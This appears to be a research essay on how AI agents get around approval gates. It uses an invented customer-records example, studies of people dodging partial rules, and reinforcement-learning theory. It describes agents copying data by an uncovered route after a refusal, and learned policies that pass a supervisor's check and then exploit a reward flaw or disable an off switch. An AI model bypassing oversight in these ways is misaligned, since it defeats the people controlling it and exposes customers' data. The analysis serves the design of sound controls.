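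The case in the bottom row needs a different solution, because the manager has said no and a deputy should not overrule that. But the call centre still has customers to phone. The company could provide a page that lets call centre staff open one complaint at a time, shows only what they need for the call, and records each viewing. The manager would need to approve the page only once, and the agent could then use it in seconds to finish the job legitimately. DGUV's condition on new operating modes applies here too. If the page accepted any file the agent uploaded, it would become a fifth route to the effect.

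A quick approved way to do a task helps only when the task is legitimate. It won't stop a user who wants to get the full list out of the company, or an agent following instructions an attacker planted in a document. For those cases, the company has to guard the other routes.

### How much risk an uncovered route gives back

Suppose the gate stops 90% of the harmful attempts that reach it. If every attempt reaches the gate, 10% of the original risk remains, a tenfold reduction. If 30% of attempts move to an uncovered route, where nothing stops them, the remaining risk is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.37, or 37%. The gate then reduces the risk by a factor of only 2.7.

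The 30% is an assumption chosen to show the arithmetic. The result is the same if every attempt goes to the gate first and 30% of the refused ones then take the uncovered route, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 is also 0.37. This is useful because an observer can count what share of refusals lead to substitution.

| Share that moves to an uncovered route | Risk left by a 90% gate | Risk left by a 99% gate |
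|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% (10 times less) | 1% (100 times less) |
| 10% | 19% (5.3 times less) | 10.9% (9.2 times less) |
| 30% | 37% (2.7 times less) | 30.7% (3.3 times less) |
| 50% | 55% (1.8 times less) | 50.5% (2.0 times less) |

With 30% substitution, making the gate ten times more reliable barely reduces the risk, because even a perfect gate would leave 30% of it. Cutting substitution from 30% to 10% reduces the risk more, even with the same gate.

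The best way to cut the remaining risk depends on why the agent takes the uncovered route. Suppose a third of the attempts that take this route, or 10% of all attempts, would have used the shared folder even if email had no gate. Removing the incentive to avoid the gate would not change these attempts, so the remaining risk would fall to 19% at best. Covering the folder deals with every attempt that uses it, whatever the reason.

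A second gate on the folder, as reliable as the first and independent of it, would reduce the remaining risk to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 12.7%. This is slightly worse than the original 10%, because an agent refused by one approver can try again with another. A single check that keeps a record of the refusal would avoid this.

The calculation assumes that the harm is equally bad by either route and that the uncovered route always works. If a copy in the shared folder is easier to take back than an email, 37% is too high.

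### Gating named actions or gating the effect

The email gate covers one named action. A gate could instead sit at a point that every route to the effect must pass. Zheng and Yang (2026) describe *CONTINUITY*, a design for combining security controls on agents. They call two actions equivalent if they have the same effects, and argue that checks must cover all equivalent actions, not just one tool name. Taken literally, this definition is too narrow for the customer records. An email leaves a copy in an outside mailbox and the folder does not, so the two actions are not equivalent by that definition. The gate should still cover both, because both have the guarded effect.

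*ZeroGate* (2026), another agent design, also classifies operations by what they do. Under its rules, approval of one effect does not cover another, so permission to deploy software does not include permission to notify a new outside recipient about it. Under such a rule, the manager's approval for the call centre to see July's complaints would not let the agent send them August's.

The company could put a common gate in at least two places. It could require approval when identifiable records leave the customer database, a step every route in the list depends on. But the agent would also need approval for internal work, such as checking for duplicate entries, and the extra prompts would encourage reviewers to approve by reflex. Or the company could require approval when a file or message becomes readable to an outsider. That would produce far fewer prompts, but the mail server, file server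 and ticket system would all have to apply the same check. The gate on named emails takes less work than either, which is probably why a company would start there.

A gate on effects can also hinder an agent less than a long list of forbidden actions, because it still allows harmless uses of the same tools. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) reports tests in which checks at the point where an action takes effect enforced the rules and kept valid alternatives open.

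### Can anyone list an agent's routes?

A machine's designer can count its openings because its shape is fixed, but no one can list every action available to an agent that runs commands, because the agent can also write new programs. A company that tried to require approval for every command capable of copying a file would always miss some.

ISO 14119 covers only defeat that a designer could reasonably foresee, so it doesn't require a complete list of routes. DGUV also expects manufacturers to keep watching how people use their machines after the sale and to apply what they learn to the next design. A company could likewise add each new route to its list when it appears in the agent's logs, though somebody may still find the next route first and leak the records through it.

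A more ambitious answer is to list what an action needs to produce the effect. *AID-Guard* (2026) requires the people deploying an agent to declare the credentials, network endpoints and running processes that can bring about a protected effect, and every path through them must pass a check. In the example, the agent would not hold the password to any folder that outsiders can read. A separate program would hold it and write to the folder only after the check, so no copying script the agent wrote could write to the folder. Credentials are far easier to count than programs, but the company still has to find them all, because one forgotten password in a configuration file would reopen the route.

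Testing a gate gives only limited assurance that it cannot be bypassed. *Metis* (2026) tested a permission gate on five declared routes, with one authorised and one unauthorised change for each, and the gate decided all ten cases correctly. The test called only the permission check and carried out none of the changes. It shows that the gate recognised the five routes its designers had thought of, but *Metis* states that this result does not extend to arbitrary tools.

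The company could also attach the restriction to the data. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) starts with a hazard analysis from aviation and other high-risk fields, which looks for dangerous interactions between components as well as broken parts. It then proposes labels that travel with data, and rules that block any flow to a recipient the label excludes. If the complaints carry a "customer record" label, nobody has to predict whether the agent will use email, a folder or a ticket. Labels are harder to apply to text the agent writes itself. If everything it writes after reading a complaint inherits the label, the system will block a harmless note about the number of complaints, but if the label applies only to exact copies, a paraphrase containing a customer's name and address will get through.

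The objection rules out relying on a list of forbidden actions, but it is weaker against gates on credentials or data. It is strongest where an effect depends on something outside the company's systems, such as a colleague who reads the agent's internal summary and passes it on. No gate on the agent covers that route. If the harm could be serious enough, the company has to return to the first step in ISO 12100 and keep the records away from the agent.

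## Studies of people facing partial approval rules

The machine surveys could not count substitution, but a hospital's drug-use records can show when doctors switch to another antibiotic. Arrests and crime reports allow similar counts for drivers and offenders.

### Antibiotics that need a specialist's approval

Bacteria tend to become resistant to the antibiotics a hospital uses heavily, so many hospitals require doctors to get a specialist's approval before prescribing certain drugs. *Class Restriction of Cephalosporin Use to Control Total Cephalosporin Resistance* (Rahal, Urban and colleagues, 1998) describes a 500-bed hospital in Queens, New York, where *Klebsiella* bacteria resistant to cephalosporins, a large family of common antibiotics, were a growing problem. Until 1996, the hospital required approval only for "third-generation" cephalosporins and imipenem, a drug from another family,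 but resistant *Klebsiella* still spread. The hospital then extended the rule to nearly all cephalosporins, with exceptions for children, meningitis, single doses before surgery and a few other uses.

Cephalosporin use fell by 80.1% in a year, and cases of resistant Klebsiella fell by 44%. But Muder (1998) reports in *Controlling Antibiotic Resistance*, a commentary on the study, that imipenem use rose by 141%. Imipenem-resistant *Pseudomonas*, another bacterium that infects hospital patients, rose by 68.7%. An editorial published with the study compared the result to squeezing a balloon.

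That image makes the substitution look larger than it was. Cephalosporin use fell from 5,558 to 1,106 grams a month, while imipenem use rose from 197 to 474 grams, only 6% of the fall. Grams of different drugs are not equivalent, but even if a gram of imipenem treats twice as many patients as a gram of cephalosporin, imipenem replaced only about an eighth of the missing cephalosporins. For the rest, doctors must have prescribed other antibiotics or none. Muder points out that finding out which would require figures for alternatives such as ciprofloxacin and for total antibiotic use.

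Imipenem needed approval in both years, so the specialists restricting cephalosporins presumably approved most of the extra imipenem themselves. Each approval may have been right, since a patient with a serious infection needs some antibiotic. But a second gate does little against substitution if the approver judges every request on its own, because each prescription can be reasonable while the total increases resistance.

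The substitute caused some harm, though apparently less than the original problem. All but one of the imipenem-resistant Pseudomonas samples still responded to other antibiotics, and Rahal and colleagues conclude that bacteria resistant to several drugs became less common overall. Muder is less sure, because the study has no data on infection rates or deaths. It also has no comparison hospital. Infection control practices were identical in the two years, which rules out one alternative explanation, but the outbreak might have been fading anyway.

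The shift was much more complete in *Restriction of third-generation cephalosporin use decreases infection-related mortality*. Use of the restricted drugs fell from 168.2 to 123.5 grams a month, while use of cefepime, a newer cephalosporin, rose from 10.3 to 38.9 grams. By weight, the increase equaled 64% of the decrease. The substitute seems to have been no worse than the restricted drugs, and perhaps better. Bacteria became less resistant to the restricted drugs, and infection-related mortality fell from 36.3% to 19.3%. This study also compares two periods, so other changes may have contributed to the fall in deaths.

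Some programmes reduced harm with no obvious increase elsewhere. *Antimicrobial stewardship*, a review of ways to control antibiotic use, cites a survey of 22 institutions. Those that restricted carbapenems, the family that includes imipenem, reduced both their use of these drugs and resistance in Pseudomonas, compared with institutions that did not. Unlike the Queens study, this survey has a comparison group, though hospitals that choose to restrict a drug may also be more careful in other ways.

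At another centre, a set of measures that included prior approval cut use of the targeted antibiotics by 41% and hospital-acquired *Clostridium difficile* infections by 71% over five years. Many different antibiotics can let this gut infection take hold by disturbing the normal gut bacteria, so the infection count also reflects harm from whatever doctors prescribed instead. If they had simply moved to equally risky drugs, infections should not have fallen so far. The other measures may have contributed to the fall, and the same review still lists the shift to other drugs that promote resistance as the major drawback of restriction.

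### Waiting until nobody has to approve

An approval gate can also apply only at certain hours. LaRosa, Fishman and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluation of Antimicrobial Therapy Orders Circumventing an Antimicrobial Stewardship Program*, studied an academic hospital where doctors had to page a specialist before ordering a restricted antibiotic between 8 am and 10 pm. Overnight, doctors could start the drugs without approval but needed it the next day to continue, according to *Despite prior-approval requirements of hospitals for certain antimicrobials*, a summary by AHRQ, the US agency that funded the work.

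Between 10 and 11 pm, 57.0% of antibiotic orders were for restricted drugs, compared with 49.9% during the rest of the day. If doctors were ordering restricted drugs in place of unrestricted ones, the excess is about 7 of every 57 restricted orders, or one in eight. If they were instead adding orders held back from earlier in the evening, the excess is about 14 of every 57, or one in four. Either way, most of the restricted orders in that hour would probably have happened without the gap in coverage. The comparison is within one hospital, and patients who need an antibiotic at 10 pm may differ from those who need one at noon. The "rest of the day" is also an imperfect baseline because it includes later night hours that fall in the same gap in coverage.

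The researchers then checked how many of the restricted orders continued the next day. For surgical patients, 98.1% of those placed between 9 and 10 pm continued, but only 60.0% of those placed in the following hour did. For other patients, the figures were 84.2% and 70.8%. LaRosa and colleagues infer that the later orders were more often unnecessary or contrary to guidelines, which is probably right. The drop is weaker evidence that doctors deliberately waited until 10 pm. A specialist had already screened the 9 pm orders and rejected the bad ones, whereas the 10 pm orders were first reviewed the next morning, so fewer of them would continue even if no doctor had delayed an order. Comparing them with orders placed at 2 am, which were also unscreened but which few doctors would have delayed until then, would help separate the two explanations.

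The morning check at least limited how long an unnecessary drug could continue. Smith, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of a hybrid antimicrobial restriction process*, examined a hospital whose rules include this compromise. It allows provisional orders, partly because strict prior approval burdens the approvers, particularly after hours. Of the orders that remained provisional, 72% met the hospital's criteria for use, compared with 97% of those that infectious disease specialists started. Some patients with a legitimate need also had their treatment interrupted, which happened in 24% of cases where a specialist's order followed a provisional one.

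### Barcode scanners on hospital wards

In many hospitals, nurses scan the barcodes on the patient's wristband and the medicine before giving a dose. Software compares the scans with the patient's orders and alerts the nurse if they do not match. The nurse can override an alert or skip a scan by entering a reason.

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied how nurses used these systems at five US hospitals. They made 62 structured observations, shadowed 31 nurses, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings and took part in one hospital's analysis of how the process could fail. They also examined a month of override records from four hospitals. They identified 15 types of workaround. Some nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on doorframes or carts, or wore them on their sleeves, and scanned those instead of the wristbands.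 Others scanned one tablet's packet twice when a dose needed two tablets. The study found 31 probable causes, including chewed or soaked wristbands, dying batteries, and computer carts too big for the patient's room.

Nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of medications, or 31,772 of 307,698. They overrode the patient check 4.2% of the times they gave a patient medication. They recorded 24,620 of the medication overrides only as scanning failures, and 5,062 as missing or unreadable barcodes. They recorded only 35 as cases where scanning was slower or harder than another method, although saving time was a leading explanation in the machine surveys. The records may undercount this reason, because a nurse in a hurry has good reason to record "would not scan" instead of "too slow". Koppel and colleagues say the records can show that a cause exists but not how common it is.

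If the recorded reasons are even roughly accurate, most overrides were responses to faults. A nurse with a torn label usually has permission to give the medicine and lacks only a working scan, so the 10.3% figure is not a rate of substitution. It also leaves out some of the most worrying behaviour. A nurse who scans a copied wristband defeats the check without an override, because the software registers a correct scan whoever is in the bed.

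The study has no comparison group and did not count injuries. The researchers worked out which errors each workaround could lead to, such as giving medicine to the wrong patient. The main lesson for approval gates is that people who have to bypass a check several times a shift because it is broken will already know how to bypass it when it works and is right to stop them. The problem seems to have persisted. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a later review of interview and observation studies, still lists unusable barcodes, inflexible software and poor connectivity among the obstacles.

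### A breath test on one car

Courts and licensing authorities in many places can require a drink-driver to fit their car with an alcohol interlock, a breath tester that stops the engine from starting if the driver has been drinking. It also requires tests at random during the journey. The interlock controls only the car it is fitted to, so the driver may be able to avoid it by borrowing another.

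*Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes* (Elder, Voas and colleagues, 2011) reviews 15 studies, most of which compared drivers who had interlocks with drivers whose licences were suspended. In the nine earlier studies of drivers who had the device installed, their risk of re-arrest for drink-driving was typically a quarter of the comparison group's while it was fitted (median ratio 0.25) and almost the same after it was removed (0.93). People who accept an interlock may differ from those who do not, but the pattern was similar in the one randomised trial, where the ratio was 0.36 with the interlock and 1.33 afterwards. The second figure is uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect.

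WSIPP, Washington State's public policy institute, combined studies of repeat offenders and found that the interlock's benefit shrank by 38% after removal but did not disappear. The randomised trial and most of the studies Elder and colleagues reviewed suggest that it does disappear. If they are right, the interlock blocks drink-driving without changing drivers' inclination to do it, and we might expect these drivers to use other cars.

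Voas (2014) reports in *Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology* that police re-arrested 1.9% of a sample of New Mexico drivers with interlocks for drink-driving in a vehicle without one. Those arrests made up 76% of all re-arrests in the sample. Elder and colleagues report that interlocks cut re-arrests in New Mexico by 61 to 65%. If the 76% also applies to the drivers in those evaluations, about 37 of every 100 re-arrests expected without interlocks would remain, 28 of them in other vehicles and 9 in the car with the interlock. The invented email gate also left 37% of the risk when 30% of attempts took an uncovered route.

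The 28 is an upper limit on substitution, because some of these people would have driven someone else's car drunk even without an interlock on their own. Elder and colleagues also cite evidence that having another vehicle available did not greatly reduce the interlock's effect. Both findings can hold because most drivers with access to a second car apparently do not use it to drive drunk, while the few who do account for most of the remaining failures.

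A larger problem is that many offenders never have an interlock fitted. Only 10 to 20% choose one over a short licence suspension, and up to 80% of suspended drivers drive anyway. A court cannot order an interlock for a car the offender does not own, so someone who claims to have no car can avoid the device and then drive a relative's. In one study, a harsher alternative, electronically monitored home arrest, raised take-up to about two-thirds of offenders without any change to the device.

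In Quebec, first-time offenders with interlocks had 3.56 times as many crashes of all kinds as those with suspended licences, and in California drivers with interlocks were 84% more likely to crash. The Californians' crash rate was similar to that of drivers in general, so the increase probably came from people driving more because they legally could. A gate that replaces a ban allows more activity, which brings some harm the gate was not meant to prevent.

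### Crime that moves and crime that does not

Blocking a crime can move it elsewhere, an effect called displacement that critics of crime prevention often cite. It can also reduce crime among targets that the measure did not protect, which researchers call diffusion of benefit. *Assessing the extent of crime displacement and diffusion of benefits* (Guerette and Bower, 2017; first published in 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks and security checks. These evaluations contained 574 separate tests for side effects. Displacement appeared in 26% of those tests and diffusion in 27%.

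Displacement takes several forms, and Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks down the review's results:

| What changes | Times checked | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

A change of method is the form of displacement most like an agent copying a file instead of emailing it. It appeared in 11 of only 49 checks. Diffusion was as common as displacement across the whole sample, largely because of the results for place, where benefits spread more often than crime moved. For every other form, displacement was more common than diffusion.

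A check counts as displacement whether two burglaries moved or two hundred did, so these percentages do not mean that a quarter of blocked crimes happened elsewhere. Guerette and Bowers could compare the sizes in only 13 studies, and there the crime that moved to other places tended to be less than the crime prevented. In notes on the method, the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that many evaluations had designs too weak for a confident answer. Only 102 of the 200-odd evaluations the reviewers started with qualified, so the rest may not have looked for displacement in any usable way. Offenders can also move to crimes that victims seldom report. Still, a randomised experiment in Lowell, Massachusetts, found no significant displacement into the streets around the places police had targeted, so the low figures are not just a product of weak designs.

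The Center names motivation, familiarity and nearby opportunity as the main influences on displacement. A drug-dependent offender is more likely to look for another target than someone who steals when it is easy. Even a determined offender may not know how to commit a different crime, or the next suitable place may be too far away. After street closures and intensive policing in one part of London, many women who had sold sex there gave it up, and researchers found little sign that they had moved to other areas. When Sweden introduced new identification procedures for cheques, fraud fell sharply, with no evidence of a rise in a range of other crimes.

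### When people substitute

Whether people can abandon the goal seems to matter a great deal. A doctor who cannot prescribe a cephalosporin still has to treat the patient's infection, and using another drug is part of the job. Someone who steals only when it is easy can give up. An AI agent with an assigned task is closer to the doctor, at least if its instructions treat an unfinished task as a failure. Giving the agent an acceptable way to stop, such as reporting that approval was refused, should therefore matter more than it would for the thief.

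The effort of switching also matters. Cefepime is closely related to the drugs it replaced and just as easy to order, which may be why the shift was so large. Driving drunk in another car requires finding one and persuading its owner to lend it. Waiting until 10 pm is easy for a doctor at 9:45 and much harder at noon, so we expect most delayed orders to come from late in the evening. For an agent, trying another tool often takes just one more request, and a language model may know dozens of ways to move a file. The low displacement rates in crime partly reflect obstacles of distance and skill that agents mostly don't face, so they are a poor basis for optimism about agents. Reinforcement learning theory offers a formal way to describe this tradeoff between asking for approval and going around it.

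People also respond to what they believe a rule covers. The doctors knew exactly when the approval period ended. Offenders are often unsure how far a new measure reaches, and some avoid nearby targets that it does not protect, which is one explanation for diffusion. Keeping an approval gate's limits vague might have the same effect on an agent, but it would also make it harder for an agent trying to comply to follow the rule.

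Substitution is easier to catch by looking for missing activity as well as forbidden activity. Interlock providers check the odometer at service visits, because low mileage suggests that the owner is driving another car. Voas found it unclear whether anyone acts on the odometer reports. For the email gate, the equivalent warning sign would be a drop in approval requests while the call centre keeps receiving as many records as before.

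## Reinforcement learning theory on blocked and modified actions

Comparing two payoffs shows when an agent that maximises reward will avoid an approval gate. Suppose getting the July list to the call centre is worth V to the agent, and the manager approves a request with probability p. Asking costs c, mostly in waiting. Copying the list into the shared folder costs d more than sending the email would, and with probability q someone notices the copy and imposes a penalty F. An agent that asks, and gives up if the manager refuses, earns pV − c on average. An agent that copies without asking earns V − d − qF. Copying pays better when

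d + qF < (1 − p)V + c.

The left side is the value the agent loses by avoiding the gate. The right side is the value it loses by using the gate, which is the expected loss from refusals plus the loss from asking.

Let V = 10, p = 0.9 and c = 1, and suppose nobody checks the folder, so q = 0. The right side is then 2, and the agent avoids the gate whenever d is below 2. If the manager approves 97% of requests, the threshold falls to 1.3, of which delay accounts for 1. From there, halving the wait would lower the threshold to 0.8, while approving every request would lower it only to 1. Logs from deployed coding agents can supply a value for p, but the other quantities are harder to measure.

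### Asking first and copying after a refusal

The inequality assumes that the agent gives up after a refusal. If it can still copy the list, it can also ask first and copy only if refused, which earns pV + (1 − p)(V − d − qF) − c. This beats copying at once when d + qF is more than c/p, or about 1.11 in the first example. Once the manager has refused, neither c nor p affects the choice, and the agent copies whenever d + qF is less than V, which is 10. So when d + qF is between 1.11 and 10, the agent requests approval every time and goes around every refusal, and the threshold of 2 greatly understates the problem.

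A faster response from the manager doesn't reduce copying after a refusal, but rewarding the agent for stopping does. If the agent earns 6 for reporting the refusal, it copies only when d + qF is less than 10 − 6 = 4. A penalty can also deter copying, but if d is 5 and stopping earns nothing, qF has to reach 5, for example through a 50% chance of losing 10.

Greater capability can lower d, because an agent that writes scripts easily needs less effort to copy a file. A more capable agent may also find more routes around the gate. Only the known route with the lowest d matters, so finding another may lower d but cannot raise it. However, a better agent may also predict what the manager will approve and word its requests accordingly, which raises p and reduces the incentive to bypass the gate.

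The model does not cover an agent that values permission itself, because delivering the list against the manager's refusal is not worth V to that agent. Setting q to 1 and F to a large number only approximates such an agent. A valuable enough task would still outweigh F, but an agent that treats a refusal as final would obey it however valuable the task was.

### Decision processes with modified actions

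A learning agent estimates the value of its actions from experience because it does not start out knowing V, p or c. Its behaviour therefore depends on what the learning algorithm records when somebody blocks an action.

The standard model of states, actions and rewards is a *Markov decision process*. It also specifies the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The best policy maximises the expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ and so on. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The model assumes that the action the policy selects always happens.

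*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) drops that assumption. Its *modified-action Markov decision process* adds a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a takes place in state s when the agent's policy is π. If a manager refuses half of all emails, the probability that an email goes out is half the probability that the policy selects one. The function can depend on the whole policy, so it can also describe an overseer who tests the agent elsewhere before letting it act.

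An agent can avoid such modifications by steering towards states where the overseer interferes less, or by choosing an action in the current state that the overseer leaves alone. Substitution can take either form, and some algorithms learn only one.

### What four learning algorithms do

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a table of estimates. The entry Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. After each step, the algorithm moves the entry part of the way towards a target:

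Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[target − Q(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate, and a is the action that really took place, even if the policy selected another. Langlois and Everitt distinguish two forms of Sarsa, because an override makes it ambiguous which "next action" the target should use:

- **Q-learning** uses r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward plus the highest estimate for any next action.
- **Virtual Sarsa** uses r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is a next action drawn from the agent's own policy, as if nobody could override it.
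- **Empirical Sarsa** uses the same formula, but a′ is the next action that really takes place.

Black-box policy search keeps no table. It tries out whole policies and keeps the ones that earn the most.

Suppose the agent starts by either opening the email program, which gives a reward of 0, or copying the list to the shared folder, which gives 8 and ends the task. In the email program, it can send the list for a reward of 10 or close the program for 0. The manager refuses half of the attempts to send, and each refusal closes the program. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1).

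All three tables end up with 10 for sending, because that entry changes only when an email goes out. A refused attempt updates the entry for closing the program. The algorithms differ in the value they give to opening the program. Q-learning gives it 10, the higher of 10 and 0. Virtual Sarsa also gives it 10 once its policy has settled on sending. Empirical Sarsa averages over what actually happens next and gives it 5. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa therefore choose email, although it earns them only 5 on average and the folder would earn 8. Empirical Sarsa chooses the folder, as does policy search, which compares 5 with 8.

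Now suppose the agent can either send or copy in the same state. Empirical Sarsa values sending at 10 and copying at 8, so it tries to send. Policy search is the only algorithm that copies.

| Algorithm | Chooses a route before reaching the gate | Chooses a route at the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | email | email |
| Virtual Sarsa | email | email |
| Empirical Sarsa | folder | email |
| Policy search | folder | folder |

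Langlois and Everitt prove more generally that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best if nobody modified any action. Policy search looks for the best policy given the modifications. Empirical Sarsa accounts for future modifications but ignores the current one, and in some cases its equations have no solution.

The proofs for the table-based algorithms require every action to take place infinitely often in every state. A manager who refuses every email breaks this condition, because the table entry for sending then keeps its starting value.

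### Experiments with an overseer

Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms in a small artificial environment. The agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and the environment reverses one choice in ten. Either way, the agent can complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Proper completion earns 2 in reality and 0 in simulation, while exploiting the flaw earns 3 in reality and 1 in simulation. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a reward of −3.

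Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The averages below follow from the rewards and the one-in-ten reversals.

| Algorithm | Learned behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | choose reality, try to exploit the flaw, get caught | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | chooses simulation and exploits the flaw there | 0.6 |
| Policy search | chooses reality, passes the check, exploits the flaw | 2.7 |
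| Proper completion, for comparison | chooses reality and completes the task | 1.8 |

Empirical Sarsa's result resembles substitution, because the agent moved to where nobody supervised it. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa earned the least reward, but Langlois and Everitt argue that these two agents are preferable because their failures show the overseer that the reward is flawed. Policy search needed far more training data than the others, so a short test might have missed what it eventually learned.

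Two other experiments used small grid worlds adapted from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of test environments. In one, the agent could disable its own off switch. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while Empirical Sarsa and policy search disabled it. In the other, the agent could drink whisky, which earned a small reward but made most of its later actions random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and policy search avoided it. An algorithm that ignores overrides also ignores damage to itself, unless the designer treats the two differently.

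### Refusals that the agent can see

The designer can do this by choosing what counts as the action. If the algorithm records the action the agent selected instead of the one that took place, it treats the override as part of the environment. In the email example, a refused attempt then counts as a send that earned 0. The estimated value of sending falls to 5, and even a Q-learning agent learns to copy the list to the folder.

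This probably better describes a language-model agent behind an approval gate, since the agent can read each refusal. If a developer trains the model on conversations that contain refusals, the request is the action and the refusal is its result. The model would then lose the protection that Q-learning gets from not observing overrides.

Developers also usually train language models by *policy gradient*, which raises the probability of actions that preceded a high reward. Langlois and Everitt found that REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, behaved differently from the other four algorithms, and left a precise explanation to later work. An analysis in *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) may partly explain the difference. It shows that when an overseer replaces an action, that step contributes nothing to the update, so the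 policy may stay unreliable in the states where overseers often step in. Earlier steps still contribute. In the two-step example, a policy-gradient agent would learn to favour the folder because copying leads to a reward of 8, while opening the email program leads to 5 on average.

### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) introduced the idea of training an agent to ignore overrides. It describes a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it does, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Outdoor work then earns 0.5 on average, ignoring the time the robot takes to get outside, so the robot learns to stay inside even though the person only wanted to keep it dry.

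An interruption temporarily replaces an agent's policy with a fixed one, such as "stop moving". An agent is *safely interruptible* if interruptions during learning do not permanently change what it learns. More exactly, its own policy must approach the one that would be optimal if no interruption ever happened again.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and ordinary Sarsa is not. In their counterexample, one path gives a reward of 1 per step but exposes the agent to interruptions, and another gives 0.9 without interruptions. If interruptions are frequent enough, Sarsa learns to take the 0.9 path, much as an agent might accept a slightly worse route that no approval gate covers. Their modified algorithm, Safe Sarsa, updates its estimates with an action drawn from the agent's own policy, as Virtual Sarsa does.

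The proof for these algorithms assumes a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and unlimited exploration. Some interruptions must therefore fail, at least early on. The chance that an interruption takes effect must rise towards 100%, but slowly enough for the agent to keep trying every action. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, the chance could still be only about 93% after a million steps. A developer might accept that failure rate in a sandbox, but not with real customer records.

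Safe interruptibility also assumes that the reward is correct and that the agent should learn nothing from the interruption. Those assumptions suit the robot in the rain, but a manager who refuses to release records usually wants the agent to learn something from the refusal. A safely interruptible agent would keep requesting the same email indefinitely, and the gate would not make it switch to another route. But if copying the list to the folder were already easier than emailing it, the agent would copy it with or without the gate.

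Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods can easily be made safely interruptible. They also say interruptions the agent knows about in advance may need a completely different solution. Approval rules with fixed hours, like the hospital's 10 pm cut-off, create interruptions of this kind.

### Removing an action, penalising it or limiting its effect

Making an agent indifferent to a gate does not stop it from exposing the records by other routes. To protect them, the restriction has to apply to the effect, whichever action causes it. Suppose the agent can earn a reward of 10 by emailing the full list, 9 by copying it to the shared folder, 8 by pasting it into a support ticket, or 6 by sending a version without names and addresses. The first three let outsiders read identifiable records.

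| Restriction | What the agent does | Reward | How often outsiders can read the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | emails the list | 10 | every time |
| Remove the email action | copies the list | 9 | every time |
| Penalise email by 5 | copies the list | 9 | every time |
| Allow the effect in at most 10% of tasks | emails 10% of the time, otherwise sends the safe version | 6.4 | 10% |
| Never allow the effect | sends the safe version | 6 | never |

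The last two rows are examples of a *constrained* Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises reward subject to a limit on some expected cost. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a version that limits visits to unsafe states:

maximise expected reward, subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ · 1(sₜ is unsafe)] ≤ ξ.

The indicator 1(…) equals 1 when the state at time t is unsafe and 0 otherwise, and ξ is the limit. The constraint depends only on the state, not on whether an email, a copy or a ticket led to it. If there is no discounting and each task ends as soon as outsiders gain access, the sum is the frequency of that effect.

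Penalising the effect instead of the email would also cover every route. With a penalty of 5, the three unsafe routes earn 5, 4 and 3, so the agent sends the safe version for 6. The coverage therefore comes from recognising the effect. The constraint has the added advantage of still holding when the stakes change. If an urgent case raised the value of emailing the full list to 12, the agent would earn 7 after the penalty and send it, but the constraint would still stop it.

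A fixed penalty cannot reliably produce the 10% row either. The agent always emails the list if the penalty is below 4 and never does if it is above 4. At exactly 4, the two options earn the same, so the agent has no incentive to choose the right mixture. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives the general argument, and *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) proves that no fixed reward for states and actions can express every goal of this kind. Algorithms avoid this problem by adjusting the penalty during learning or by calculating the mixture directly, as Altman does in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*.

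For a serious leak, a company would presumably want the last row. A limit above zero on the average still permits occasional disasters, and Wachi and colleagues also describe stricter constraints that must hold in every run. When the limit is zero, the two kinds of constraint are equivalent, because a count that is never negative can average zero only if it is always zero, leaving aside events of probability zero.

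All of this depends on whether the agent's model of the world records the effect. If the state includes where the list is stored but not who can read the folder, the copy counts as safe. The constraint also shapes what the agent learns but does not block any action, so an agent that has learned it imperfectly can still leak the list.

### Fewer refusals can mean more substitution

Removing an action can increase the use of uncovered routes even if nothing rewards them. One simple method, which Langlois and Everitt use as an example, is to scale up the probabilities of the remaining actions until they add up to 1. Suppose a policy emails the list 70% of the time, sends the safe version 20% of the time and copies the list 10% of the time. Without email, it sends the safe version 67% of the time and copies the list 33% of the time, so the restriction increases copying by 23 percentage points.

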